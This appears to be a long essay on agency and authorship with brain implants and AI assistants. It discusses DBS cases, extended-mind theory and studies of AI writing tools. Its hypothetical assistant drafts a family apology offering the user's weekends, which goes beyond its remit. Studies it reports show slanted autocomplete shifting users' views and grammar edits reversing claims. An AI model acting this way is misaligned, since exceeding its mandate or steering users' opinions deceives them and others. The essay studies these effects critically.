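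A weaker version of the test, which asks only whether a person can take over when something goes wrong, avoids this objection. Someone who drives home out of habit still brakes when a child runs into the road. Sarah has this kind of control over her dinner invitation, which she can think about and withdraw. The woman at the funeral doesn't have it over her mood, because she can't make herself feel grief even after she notices that something is wrong. One researcher whom Muñoz and colleagues interviewed suggested that a device could alert patients before it changes its output and let them override it. That would restore some control, but with up to 300 bursts a day, it would also remind Sarah of her illness every few minutes.

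Frankfurt's test, endorsement on reflection, is easier to meet. Sarah can't feel the bursts, but she doesn't need to, as long as she accepts the resulting motives as hers when she thinks about them. Her remark about her best self suggests that she does. She could also endorse the treatment as a whole but disown its effects on one afternoon, which seems the right thing to say about the funeral.

But stimulation may affect the reflection too, as the Amsterdam researchers objected. Doctors turned the stimulation down for the Dutch Parkinson's patient before they asked him to choose. With Sarah, that would only replace one possible distortion with another, because without treatment she was so depressed that she thought her life was not worth living, so there may be no neutral state in which to ask her. If DBS restores a depressed patient's autonomy, as *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing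 DBS-Treatment* suggests it may, the stimulated Sarah is the better judge. Her daily limit still offers a modest check. If at ten in the evening, a couple of hours after the last burst, she still approves of what she did that day, then at least her approval didn't come from a burst a few seconds earlier.

Some philosophers instead judge a motive by how it came about. Marya Schechtman, whose view Lavazza reports, holds that a change of character after DBS disrupts a person's identity in a way that natural development does not. On her view, the patient has new passions, and treats them as reasons, because a current altered his brain and not because of anything he saw, learned or thought about. By this test Sarah's dinner invitation is suspect, however pleased she is with it.

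Müller and colleagues reply that this confuses what is natural with what is good. A person may decide before the operation that relief is worth some change in her character. The reply seems right, and Sarah's history strengthens it. She didn't reason her way into her depression, so if the cause of her good mood means it isn't hers, her earlier despair wasn't hers either. The test works better in a narrower form. Lavazza quotes John Christman's definition of autonomy, which requires that a person's motives not be the product of "manipulative or distorting external forces". Sarah asked for the current and understood its purpose, so it is external but hardly manipulative. The narrower test depends on what she agreed to, which is hard to settle when the device's output keeps changing. One researcher said in an interview that the intervention is almost a new one at each moment.

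The relational test starts from the fact that people seldom act entirely alone. In 2017 the philosopher Sara Goering and colleagues proposed an account of relational agency in which other people help to make someone an agent by recognising her intentions and helping her to carry them out. If a friend knows that Sarah wants to see people again and comes to collect her, going out is still Sarah's own action. On this account a device can give the same kind of support. Brown develops the idea for DBS, arguing that the device can support or burden a user's agency and that users need skills for managing the partnership. Brown also describes Françoise Baylis's related view that identity is a temporary balance between how a person describes herself and how others describe her. On that view, who the woman at the funeral was that afternoon depends partly on how the other mourners would describe her.

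Wajnerman Paz (2024), in *Identifying Relational Applications of Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment Resistant Depression*, objects that some devices take over the self-regulation they are supposed to support. An autonomous person has to regulate her own motives to some degree. Wajnerman Paz argues that stimulating the ventral capsule and ventral striatum, the area in Sarah's case, supports this self-regulation, whereas stimulating another common target for depression, the subgenual cingulate gyrus, overrides it by acting on motives directly. If so, two patients might recover equally well, but only the one whose self-regulation was supported would own her later actions.

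Sarah does not clearly belong on the favourable side of that line. Scangos and colleagues think her stimulation target may work well against loss of pleasure because of its role in the reward pathway, which sounds at least partly like a direct effect on motivation. But the general objection is a good one. The relational account needs a standard for telling support from takeover, and Wajnerman Paz's standard, self-regulation, is close to control. The relational test therefore can't replace the other three, though it includes people they leave out.

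In *Neuroessentialism in discussions about the impact of closed loop technologies*, Racine, Quintal and Sample (2017) criticise Goering and colleagues for concluding that closed-loop devices outside the brain raise no significant issues of identity or agency. They argue that a truly relational account has to include such devices, and that evidence about the artificial pancreas, which monitors and delivers insulin, supports this. If relationships are what matter, it is hard to see why the account should exclude devices outside the brain, and it could cover an AI assistant too.

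### Patient X and the three relations

All four tests treat the device as an influence on the patient. Tesink and colleagues ask whether it might instead be an agent itself, or part of the patient. In their hypothetical case, patient X has depression and agrees to an implant with a self-learning algorithm. She knows that the implant will change its own settings and that it is meant to steady her mood through the serotonin system, which her earlier antidepressants also acted on.

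After several months, the device detects the start of a depressive episode and responds with a pattern of stimulation that nobody planned. The pattern activates dopamine reward circuits and puts X into a drug-like euphoria. The episode does not develop, but X becomes impulsive and less able to control herself.

Tesink and colleagues think X arguably did not agree to the device's adjustment. They compare the device to a surgeon who has permission to remove an ovarian cyst, sees some suspicious but not life-threatening spots, and carries out a second procedure without waking the patient to ask. Agreeing to a device that adapts does not mean agreeing to every change it makes. So someone or something may have infringed X's mental rights, meaning her moral or legal rights against interference with her mind.

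Only a moral agent can infringe a right. Lightning that triggers a seizure interferes with a person's mind without wronging them, and so does a cat that makes someone delirious by urinating in a water tank. Tesink and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that X's device is a moral agent in a minimal sense, meaning that it operates without direct human control, interacts with its surroundings and adapts. They acknowledge that many philosophers also require consciousness. They set aside the question of blame, which does not have to fall on the agent that infringed the right. Sarah's device, with its fixed threshold, would barely qualify as a minimal agent.

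Whether X's device can infringe her rights then depends on how it is related to her. Tesink and colleagues distinguish three possibilities.

If X and the device are **two separate agents**, the device acts on her brain as another person might. The euphoria goes beyond what she agreed to, and the device can infringe her rights.

X and the device might instead be **one extended agent**. A device that helps produce many of X's moods and intentions plays a role similar to that of her visual cortex, which also influences her decisions. At some point it may be impossible to separate the device's contribution from hers. The euphoria would then be something one part of X did to another, like an unwanted memory coming to mind. People do not normally have rights against themselves.

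The third possibility is a **hybrid**, in which X and the device are separate agents that sometimes act as one, as members of a group do. Her rights would apply only when they act separately. This seems closest to how people describe living with such devices, but it is hard to apply. Members of a group act together because each has some awareness of what the others intend, whereas X has no idea what her device is about to do. Tesink and colleagues concede that joint action may be hard to tell from separate action. On the account of shared intention that they cite, the euphoria looks like the device acting separately, since X had no part in the intention.

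### Can a device be too close to violate anyone's rights?

The one-agent view implies that the more deeply a device is integrated into someone's moods and decisions, the less it can violate her rights, and that once it is fully integrated it can't violate them at all. This is odd, because X would lose this protection when she needed it most.

A defender of the view can reply that this implies less than it seems to. Other people could still infringe X's rights, for example by hacking the device. Tesink and colleagues allow that the euphoria might still count as interference. A doctor would also have good reason to stop it whether or not it infringed a right. Cassinadri goes further and argues that people can have rights against parts of their own extended minds. Under this proposal, the law would protect both the extended mind and the mind the person has without the device, and it would protect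 the latter more strongly if the device manipulates her. X could then form one agent with her device and still have a complaint against it.

These replies show that the one-agent view can accommodate the odd result, but they do not make it persuasive in X's case. The argument for the view rests on how much the device contributes to X's mental life, which seems to be the wrong measure. Someone who secretly drugged her coffee every morning would also contribute a great deal to her moods, but nobody would conclude that he had become part of her. The visual cortex is part of her presumably because it works together with the rest of her mind, so that she can look again if something seems wrong.

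Tesink and colleagues also mention the argument that anyone who does something to herself implicitly waives her right against it. This doesn't fit X either, because she didn't know about the new pattern and so couldn't have waived anything. The odd result therefore counts against any version of the one-agent view that treats causal involvement as enough. A version that also required X to be able to control or endorse what the device does would avoid this result, because it would not count the euphoria as her own doing.

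### A quarrel in the family

The same tests can be applied to an assistant outside the head. Suppose the project manager with the wristband now has a more capable assistant, which has access to her messages. At breakfast it hears her side of a phone argument with her sister about who will look after their father. By noon it has drafted a reply that apologises for her tone and offers to take their father every other weekend. On her way into a meeting, she notices a draft to her sister, assumes it is conciliatory, and sends it unread.

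Sending the message was her own act in the weaker sense of control. She could have read the text, changed it or left it until the evening, whereas Sarah has no such opportunity with a burst. But the sender controlled only whether a message went out, not the offer of weekends in it.

She can't have endorsed the offer when she pressed send, because she didn't know about it. If she reads the message that evening and thinks it fair, she may adopt the offer as her own, and it would be a little pedantic to insist that it was never hers. But her sister may have replied warmly by then, and it is hard to reject an offer that has just ended a quarrel. If she is appalled, she will have to tell her sister that she didn't mean it, which may be worse than sending nothing.

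The causal history is less troubling than X's in one way. Nothing has altered her brain or given her a new desire, so Schechtman's worry about implanted motives doesn't arise. But the offer may not have come from any motive of hers. Much depends on what she allowed the assistant to do. If she set it up to draft replies about meetings, an offer of every other weekend resembles the surgeon's second procedure. If she asked it to help her make peace with her sister, the apology at least came from something she wanted.

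That request would matter to the relational test as well. If she always means to apologise and always puts it off, the assistant acted on an intention she already had, as a tactful husband might have done. But the offer of weekends went beyond that intention, and the relationship also involves her sister, who believes the offer came from someone who thought about their father and decided to do more. The draft may have eased the conflict in the family and still misled her sister about the person she was making peace with.

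So the tests disagree about the same tap on a screen. The control test counts the sending as her action, the endorsement test can't settle whether the offer is hers until she has read it, and the other two depend on what she had asked for and what her sister took the message to be. The disagreement is less puzzling if we separate sending the message from deciding to make the offer. She did send the message, and her sister can reasonably expect her to deal with the consequences, but she had not decided to give up her weekends. She would have passed all four tests if she had opened the draft, deleted the offer of her weekends and sent the apology, which would have taken perhaps twenty seconds.

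## How far does the comparison with implants hold?

The project manager could have opened the draft before sending it, but Sarah can't inspect a burst. That difference alone might make implants a poor guide to assistants, so it helps to write out the argument that connects them.

1. Some implants adapt to the patient, work opaquely, run continuously and become part of how the patient sees herself. Implants like these have changed patients' agency.
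2. AI assistants have the same features.
3. So assistants will probably change their users' agency in similar ways.

This is an argument from analogy, so it holds only if AI assistants share the features of implants that caused the changes in patients. Sarah's implant and Bee both run on batteries, for example, but that is no reason to expect similar changes in Bee's users.

### Which features caused the changes?

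Assistants adapt to their users far more than most of these implants did. The stimulators of the Amsterdam patients and the Dutch man with Parkinson's disease didn't adapt at all, and Sarah's had a fixed threshold. The only device that rewrote its own rule belonged to a hypothetical patient, patient X. Adaptation therefore can't explain the changes researchers have documented. It may matter in future implants. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay on AI in brain devices, warns that a controller which keeps learning could drift gradually and silently away from the behaviour its makers had tested. An assistant might drift too, but the essay's warning is a forecast about implants and isn't based on any patient's experience.

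Opacity can mean that nobody knows why a system did something. According to the same essay, neither patient nor clinician can inspect a deep network's reasons for a stimulation decision. The project manager likewise cannot find out why her assistant offered those weekends. Ordinary DBS involves no hidden reasoning, because a clinician sets the current. But some patients, such as the two Parkinson's patients with hypomania, failed to see how stimulation affected them, probably because it had dulled their insight. An assistant has no comparable effect on a person's insight, but it can hide its influence by leaving things out. For example, someone who reads three suggested replies cannot judge the ones the assistant didn't show.

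The comparison holds better for continuity. Patient 3's warning light reminded her of her epilepsy all day, while Patient 6 took comfort from having the device beside her every night. An always-on wristband has this constant presence, which a chat window mostly lacks.

Integration looks more like a result than a cause. Patient 6 came to feel that the device was part of her after it had helped her for some time. Integration could still affect what happens next, since people are less inclined to question what they regard as their own. Assistants may become integrated quickly because they work in words, as people's thinking often does. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coin the word "midtended" for work that falls between what a person intends from within and what an outside process contributes. *Transforming Agency* (2024)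 goes further, describing this kind of extended agency as more intimate than any earlier kind. Both are philosophical proposals that don't rest on a comparison with people who have implants.

The best explanation for the DBS cases is that an electric current acted on brain circuits involved in mood and impulse. The argument leaves this out, and assistants have no such current. The comparison is much better for the seizure-warning implant, which, like most assistants, affects people by giving them information. Its users reported confidence, dependence, gloom and, in Patient 4's case, indifference, and none became manic. However, this comparison has the least evidence behind it, because Gilbert and colleagues interviewed only six of the implant's users.

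### Why the skull might not matter

A philosopher could object that all this gives too much weight to where a device sits. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) compares three ways of judging whether a shape on a screen will fit into a socket. A person can rotate the shape in her head, press a button that rotates it on the screen, or use an imaginary neural implant that rotates it as fast as the computer would. If the implant's rotation counts as part of her thinking, Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to exclude the button's. In the computer game Tetris, the source of the example, rotating a piece 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the head and about 300 with the button, including the time to select the button. Players often rotate a piece to find out whether it fits, so the button helps them think as well as act.

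Clark and Chalmers generalise this into what philosophers now call the parity principle. If a part of the world does something we would readily call thinking if it happened in the head, then that part of the world is part of the thinking. They apply the idea to beliefs through Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook. Otto looks up a museum's address in the notebook, while Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that both of them believed the museum was on 53rd Street before they checked, because the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga.

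The notebook qualifies because of how Otto uses it:

- he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant;
- he can get at the information easily;
- he automatically endorses what he finds there;
- he consciously endorsed it at some earlier time, which is why it is there. (Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether a belief requires this.)

They add that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. Neil Levy, a philosopher who works on neuroethics, developed this into a general claim that changes to the external aids people think with deserve the same moral scrutiny as changes inside the brain. On this view, altering Otto's notebook would be close to tampering with his memory, and so would a company quietly rewriting Bee's summaries of its wearer's conversations.

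Assistants fit Otto's conditions rather badly. Bee is always available and easy to consult, but its wearer never approved most of what it has stored. The automatic endorsement condition is a bigger problem. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), automatic endorsement is the main way human-AI teams go wrong, so anyone who uses a language model well fails the condition. A model used this way is "consulted, not extended". The paper prefers Hernández-Orallo and Vold's term "AI extenders", which drops the requirement and draws attention to dependency, manipulation and the loss of skills. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) adds that an assistant, unlike a notebook, has enough autonomy to act against its user's expectations. The paper therefore treats assistants as agents and not merely as parts of the user's mind, without attributing psychological states to them.

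Clark has since loosened the conditions. In *Shifting boundaries, extended minds*, White, Clark and colleagues (2025) imagine Utto, who works from home and is often anxious. A system uses sensors in his house and on his body to learn when he struggles. It slows his incoming email while he concentrates, moves tasks to suit his energy, and makes frivolous purchases more awkward. Utto never consults it, so there is nothing for him to endorse. White and colleagues conclude that the old conditions suit notebooks better than background technology, and that the system can still extend Utto's mind because it supports the body's own ways of anticipating and regulating stress. They think the boundaries of the mind keep shifting. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that Clark, Smart and Clowes have also argued that language models which look up outside documents are structured much like an extended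 mind.

In *The use and abuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for human enhancement*, Erler and Müller (2023) describe Theodore, who always has an AI adviser for moral questions at hand and accepts whatever it recommends. Under the original conditions for calling an assistant part of the user's mind, the adviser's reasoning may count as Theodore's own. Awkwardly, he then has a better claim to have done the thinking the less he questions the adviser, much like the odd result that the one-agent view gave for patient X. Erler and Müller note that this defence of Theodore depends on a controversial theory. They prefer a simpler defence, that he could examine the adviser's justification and overrule it.

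The moral claim doesn't depend on the theory. In Levy's weaker version of the claim, if a reason for objecting to a change in the brain also applies to a change outside it, so does the objection. Distorting someone's judgment without consent is wrong whether the change is inside the brain or outside it. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) similarly argues that anyone who systematically disrupts the setting in which a person reasons needs a proportionate justification, even if the system is only scaffolding for the mind. If an assistant impaired its user's judgment as badly as stimulation impaired the Dutch patient's, it would be as serious a matter, but whether any assistant does so is an empirical question that the parity principle can't answer.

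### Influences that a person can weigh

Parity seems to erase a distinction drawn by the legal scholars Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel between direct interference, which acts on the brain without passing through perception, and indirect influence, which a person perceives and can weigh. In *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech*, Bublitz, Chandler and colleagues (2025) apply a similar contrast to consumer implants. They argue that brain stimulation bypasses the senses and the processing that normally follows, so people have much less control over it, if any. An assistant's suggestion to go for a run arrives as a sentence, so the project manager can think it silly, ask her husband or ignore it, as Patient 4 ignored his warnings.

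This is a good reason not to expect DBS-like effects from a chatbot, but a weaker one for trusting every device outside the head. Utto reads each email that reaches him, but he can't weigh the delay, because he doesn't know about it. White and colleagues also imagine lights that pulse in a rhythm chosen to influence his brain activity. The light enters through his eyes, yet it gives him nothing to consider. Cassinadri's two linked brains were the reverse case, because the link was direct but left room for questions. So the useful distinction is between influences that a person can notice and answer and those she can't, which matches the boundary of the skull only roughly.

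People also fail to weigh things they could. The project manager could have checked every part of her draft, but she sent it without reading it. She is still in a better position than Sarah, because she can decide to read the next one.

### Danaher's framework and the problem of habit

Philosophers were debating AI assistants before language models made the assistants fluent. In *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* (2018), Danaher treats them as a way to outsource mental work, like notebooks and calculators. Danaher asks how each act of outsourcing changes a person's other tasks and skills, and finds none of the usual objections decisive.

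Danaher assesses autonomy using three conditions from the philosopher Joseph Raz. A person must understand some rationale for her choice, have an adequate range of valuable options, and be free from coercion and manipulation. Opaque recommendations might threaten the first condition, but someone who defers to an assistant usually has an understandable reason for doing so. Assistants may help with the second, since people often face too many options. Danaher worries most about manipulation. The legal scholar Karen Yeung had described "hypernudging", in which a system keeps rearranging a person's options based on her past behaviour. Danaher thinks this differs from ordinary nudging only in degree, and points out that the Church shaped Europeans' choices for centuries, often more restrictively. Users can also veto an assistant's influence, or stop using it, if they judge that it isn't making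 them happy.

The implant cases weaken that last reassurance. Danaher treats people as the authority on whether a choice has made them happy, but most of the Amsterdam patients who became hypomanic enjoyed it and wanted more. A veto protects people only while they can tell that they are being influenced and the influence has not changed their judgment. Both conditions are likely to hold when an assistant recommends a film, but they are less certain when it has spent a year deciding what its user sees first.

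Danaher ends with three principles for users:

- **Skills:** people should keep up their own ability if the task is valuable in itself or if they are likely to lose access to the assistant.
- **Autonomy:** they should treat an assistant's influence with the same discernment as other influences on their choices, and welcome its filtering where there are too many options.
- **Relationships:** they should not hand over acts whose value lies in giving someone their attention.

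By these standards the printer ink was a good thing to delegate and the apology to the sister a poor one.

The principle about relationships leads Danaher to what he calls the paradox of internal automaticity. A person who hears "I love you" may say it back without thinking, just as an app might send the words for him. The argument runs:

1. Critics object to the app because it bypasses immediate, conscious intention.
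2. Habits bypass immediate, conscious intention too.
3. So if bypassing is what makes the app objectionable, the habitual reply is equally objectionable.
4. Hardly anyone objects to habits in general, so critics must either explain the difference or soften their objection.

Danaher considers several replies critics could make. They could accept that thoughtlessness is a fault in both cases. They could say that people control their habits better than they control a company's software, although culture instils many habits, such as deference to social superiors, that serve other people's interests. Or they could favour habits because these have deeper biological and cultural roots, but that doesn't justify the preference.

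Bauer and Dubljević (2019), in *AI Assistants and the Paradox of Internal Automaticity*, reject the paradox. They argue that a large amount of internal automaticity is essential to people's sense of autonomy, and therefore good, whereas external automaticity is not. Their claim about internal automaticity is convincing, since someone who had to think about every step while walking would have little attention left for deciding where to go. But external aids also free attention, so that benefit can't be the whole difference between the two.

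Sarah's implant makes the contrast harder to draw. It is inside her head and runs automatically, yet she didn't acquire it through practice and can't interrupt it as she could a habit. The ink order runs on Amazon's computers, but it resembles a habit more than the implant does because it follows an instruction that the project manager wrote and could cancel. Bauer and Dubljević are right that the two kinds of automaticity can differ morally, but "internal" then has to mean something like "that the person formed and can correct", and an assistant can partly meet that description.

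### Safer in some ways, riskier in others

The strongest point in favour of assistants is that people can read, refuse or ignore their suggestions, and can usually put the device away without surgery. An assistant can also strengthen self-control. *Human autonomy with AI in the loop* argues that recommender systems can do this by filtering information, but can also act as "remote control" by limiting what a person is free to do.

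But assistants affect more of daily life than implants do. A seizure warning affects decisions about baths, cooking and going out. The project manager's assistant deals with her car, her meetings, her exercise and her sister, and the combined effect of its influence may be harmful even if each small influence is harmless. Nobody has shown this in implant patients, because no warning device has covered so many parts of a person's life.

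AI assistants also serve commercial aims. Erler and Müller point out that a company could program an adviser to steer users towards what suits the company or its business partners. Implant makers want to make money too, but the maker of Sarah's stimulator did not use it to sell her other products. Amazon makes Bee and also runs a shop that subscribers can connect it to.

Wristband users also lack a clinician. The families of the two hypomanic patients could complain to doctors, who readjusted the stimulation. If Bee made the project manager irritable or credulous, her husband could tell her so, but nobody would have the job of examining her and changing the settings. Bublitz and colleagues warn that clinical studies may not carry over to consumer implants, because people use consumer products differently and without a physician's oversight, and this warning applies at least as well to wristbands.

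The users also differ. Most implant patients had an illness that had taken away some of their agency, which is why so many of the Amsterdam patients could feel freer after surgery. A healthy person has less to regain, so an assistant is unlikely to help them as much. Someone like Otto might gain a great deal, and so might people who are short of money or time. Danaher cites research suggesting that scarcity takes up mental capacity, some of which an assistant could free.

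### Which inferences survive

Deep brain stimulation (DBS) has caused mania, loss of impulse control and sudden relief, but this gives no direct reason to expect the same effects from an AI assistant. Electrical current produced those effects, and an assistant delivers no current to the brain.

The seizure-warning implant does support a more modest inference, that continuous personal information can change how people see themselves and what they dare to do. The same kind of device can steady one person and depress another. Companies should therefore expect mixed reactions to always-on assistants, and an average satisfaction score could hide the people who do badly. Six interviews are too few to estimate how common either reaction will be.

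The tests of whether a choice is one's own apply fully to assistants, because they concern control, endorsement, history and relationships, none of which depends on brain stimulation. The doubts about self-reports apply in part. Some DBS patients failed to notice changes in themselves because of the stimulation's effects, which is not evidence about assistants. But nothing had altered the brain of the BCI user who blamed themselves for the system's wrong command, so people can misjudge their own control without such effects.

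The lessons about method also apply to AI assistants. Anyone who wants to know whether Bee has changed the project manager should ask both her and her husband, preferably before she starts wearing it as well as after.

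## Who is the author when AI completes a person's words?

In April 2025, Bradford Smith invited people on the social network X to ask him anything. Smith has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) and can't speak. He was the third person to receive a brain implant from Neuralink, one of Elon Musk's companies, and he told readers that he was typing with his brain. An essay on the website CAFE recounts that some readers noticed how polished his answers were. Smith confirmed that he had drafted them with Grok, a chatbot from another of Musk's companies.

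Smith's brain implant lets him move a cursor on his laptop but doesn't generate words. He used the cursor to give Grok some text and ask for full answers. "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft," he told MIT Technology Review, as Tangermann reports in *Nonverbal Neuralink Patient Is Using Brain Implant and Grok to Generate Replies*. One reply said that his cursor had at first "acted like a drunk mouse", and a reader can't tell whether Smith or Grok came up with that comparison. When a friend wanted gift ideas for a girlfriend who loves horses, an AI tool suggested a bouquet of carrots, and Smith picked it from the options. He called it "a creative and funny idea" and didn't pretend it was his own.

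Eran Klein, a neurologist at the University of Washington, told MIT Technology Review that AI could make BCIs much faster but somewhat less accurate. The CAFE essay, whose author was taking part in UNESCO talks on neurotechnology ethics, asks whose thoughts they are once AI has completed them. But it warns that dismissing the replies as "not really him" would take away an ability Smith had fought to regain. Before the implant, he depended on an eye tracker that worked only in low light. The most practical risk the essay raises is that a chatbot might invent details in a message about his medical treatment. Smith can guard against that by reading each draft before he posts it.

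### A language model inside the decoder

In a speech BCI, a language model can come in before the user has seen any words. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) describes the main ingredients, which fit together roughly like this:

1. Electrodes record brain activity while the user tries to speak.
2. A decoder estimates which speech sounds the activity fits, often with several candidates for each sound.
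3. A language model estimates how likely each candidate word is, given the words before it and perhaps the question someone has just asked.
4. The system combines the two estimates and shows or speaks the sentence that scores best.

Suppose a woman with ALS tries to say "I am now in pain". "Now" and "not" start with the same sound, and her signal is weak. The numbers in this example are invented.

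| Candidate | Fit with her brain signal | Language model's probability | Product | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| now | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 21% |
| not | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 79% |

Her signal favoured the right word, "now", by more than two to one, yet the screen reads "I am not in pain". The signal would have had to favour "now" by more than nine to one to override the language model. The model's estimate is reasonable, since people probably say "I am not in pain" more often than "I am now in pain", but it has no bearing on whether she is in pain today.

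Engineers can reduce the language model's influence by raising its probability to a power, called a weight. The table uses a weight of 1, and a weight of 0 would ignore the model. In this example, any weight below about 0.39 gives "now", but that setting would also let more noise into her other sentences. *Integrating Language Models into Listened and Imagined Speech Decoding from MEG* (2026) tested different weights on non-surgical brain recordings from 13 trained musicians who heard or imagined two poems. An intermediate weight worked best for both heard and imagined speech, but imagined speech needed a larger contribution from the language model, probably because its brain signal was weaker. The test used a small, fixed vocabulary, but if the pattern holds for free conversation, the software will contribute more to a sentence when the user's brain signal is weaker.

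*Brain-to-Language Decoding* identifies names, negation and unusual expressions as cases where the system needs to keep an unlikely word that matters to the user. In *From Neurons to Conversation*, Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026) write that the language model may dominate when a system decodes whole meanings instead of sounds.

The usual measure of success, the share of words a system gets wrong, doesn't capture this problem. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) describes a system with a built-in language model that got 15.67% of words wrong on one participant's recordings, or 10.22% when researchers combined several models. An earlier system of the same general kind got 24.69% wrong. That is a large gain for someone who can't speak, though the new system also had a better decoder, so the language model doesn't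 account for all of it. But if a person is trying to say "I am now in pain", this measure counts one wrong word in "I am now in pan", which any nurse would understand, and also one in "I am not in pain", which reverses the meaning.

Fluency also hides the mistake. A decoder without a language model might have produced "I am nah in pain", and the nurse would have asked again. In *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Nagarajan (2026) argues that a completion can be fluent without preserving the user's meaning or authorship. He proposes measuring this risk by keeping the decoded brain signal the same, varying only the amount of AI assistance, and asking users whether the result is what they meant.

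### Three claims that people often merge

Smith's replies and the woman's sentence raise different problems, though people might describe both as AI putting words in someone's mouth. That complaint can mean any of three things:

- **The words are not the user's.** Somebody or something else chose them.
- **The opinion is not the user's.** Either the text states a view that the user doesn't hold, or the user holds it only because of the assistant.
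- **The user does not feel like the author.** This is about the user's experience, and it can differ from whose name is on the text.

Grok chose many of Smith's words, but Smith stood by the content. The woman in pain chose four of her five words, and the fifth reversed her meaning. Someone can also feel like the author of an entire essay without noticing that an assistant influenced its opinion.

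### How closely does the text follow the user?

Even light AI editing can change what a text says. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, studied 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised a first draft in response to a human expert's comments. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three language models and compared the results with the students' own revisions. The models changed the meaning more than the students did and moved the essays in a common direction, even when told to correct only the grammar. In one essay, a grammar edit reversed the student's claim, changing "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits".

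In a separate experiment, the same researchers asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them a chatbot. The people who had it write much of their text produced nearly 70% more essays that took no side. They also said more often that the essay was not in their voice. But they chose to rely on the chatbot, and people with no firm view may have been more willing to do so.

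Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, found nearly the opposite. They asked 1,501 British adults for their views on political proposals, such as compulsory COVID-19 vaccination. Each person rated their agreement with a proposal, listed reasons and wrote a paragraph. One of three AI models then wrote a version from the rating, the reasons or the paragraph, and the person could edit it until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 readers, who didn't know that AI was involved, rated the results. With AI, writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, 7.8 points more confident and 23.4 points more informative. They also seemed more hopeful and less angry.

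The two findings may be compatible. Röttger's models always started from a stance that the writer had given, whereas Abdulhai's participants could hand over the question without saying what they thought. A model might hedge in one case and argue firmly in the other. A model can also supply a direction of its own. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports that when a model from Google's Gemma family rewrote social media posts about feminism, it made them more favourable to feminism on the whole.

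Röttger's participants could have corrected the drafts, but they edited them only 23% of the time, mostly in small ways. In 63% of cases they preferred the AI version to their own paragraph, and in about half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better. "Distortion" may not be the right word for all of the changes, because the researchers compared the AI version with how people came across in their own writing, and a hesitant paragraph can understate a firm belief. Still, most writers disliked the idea of AI making their politics seem more extreme, so at least part of the change was unwelcome.

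In a follow-up with 669 new writers, warning them that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme changed neither how often they edited nor which version they preferred. Telling the model to preserve the writer's stance didn't reliably help either. Röttger and colleagues then had the model produce several drafts and used other models, trained on readers' ratings, to pick the one closest to the writer's stance. This cut the increase in apparent extremity by about 55%, but writers preferred the AI version in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. The selected drafts also made writers seem less clear and confident, two qualities they had liked in the AI versions.

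### Can suggestions change what people think?

These studies concern what a text conveys. Researchers have to ask writers separately whether their own opinions have changed. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) did this in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They had 1,506 Americans write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused, and the researchers had secretly instructed it to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

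People who wrote with the assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue its side in their posts. Laziness explains only part of this. Those who finished quickly shifted most, but the effect was still clear among people who spent four to six minutes on five sentences. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Attitudes shifted by about a fifth of a standard deviation in either direction, which researchers usually call small. Even among people who disagreed with the assistant, only 30% noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced.

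The experiment used GPT-3, now a very old model, and a single topic on which many people have no fixed view. A newer study, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, tested harder subjects, including the death penalty and voting rights for people with felony convictions. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that more than 2,500 people took part in two experiments. Those who saw slanted suggestions moved almost half a point on a five-point scale towards the assistant's position. About three-quarters of people with AI support called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

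Warnings failed here too. "We told people before, and after, to be careful," Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. People who used none of the suggested text also shifted their views. They had to read the suggestions to reject them, so they may have been responding to an argument much as they would to a newspaper column. Declining a suggestion is therefore weaker protection than it seems, and the influence may still be harmful.

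To study how this happens, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people who had just used a similar slanted assistant, replaying each session on screen. They also reanalysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. Suggestions tended to arrive before people had worked out what they thought. Writers then asked themselves whether they agreed with the suggested sentence, which is much easier than asking what they believed. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another read every suggestion in full at first, but after about four sentences was accepting them without reading to the end.

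The session logs fit these accounts. Topics that were common in the suggestions were also common in the essays, and people who wrote alone covered a wider range. The median user took about a quarter of their text from the assistant but spent only about 10% less time writing, partly because reading suggestions takes time. Most of those interviewed felt fully in control because they could reject or change anything, but they could not choose which ideas the assistant showed them. A few noticed the slant and argued against it, but even they were writing about the assistant's topics.

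People get most of their opinions from others, and a writer who thinks over a suggested argument and accepts it has a good claim to call the resulting opinion their own. Even the participant who abandoned the benefits of social media passes the endorsement test. The way writers formed these opinions is more troubling, even if they agreed with each sentence, because the researchers hid the slant and most people thought the one-sided suggestions were balanced.

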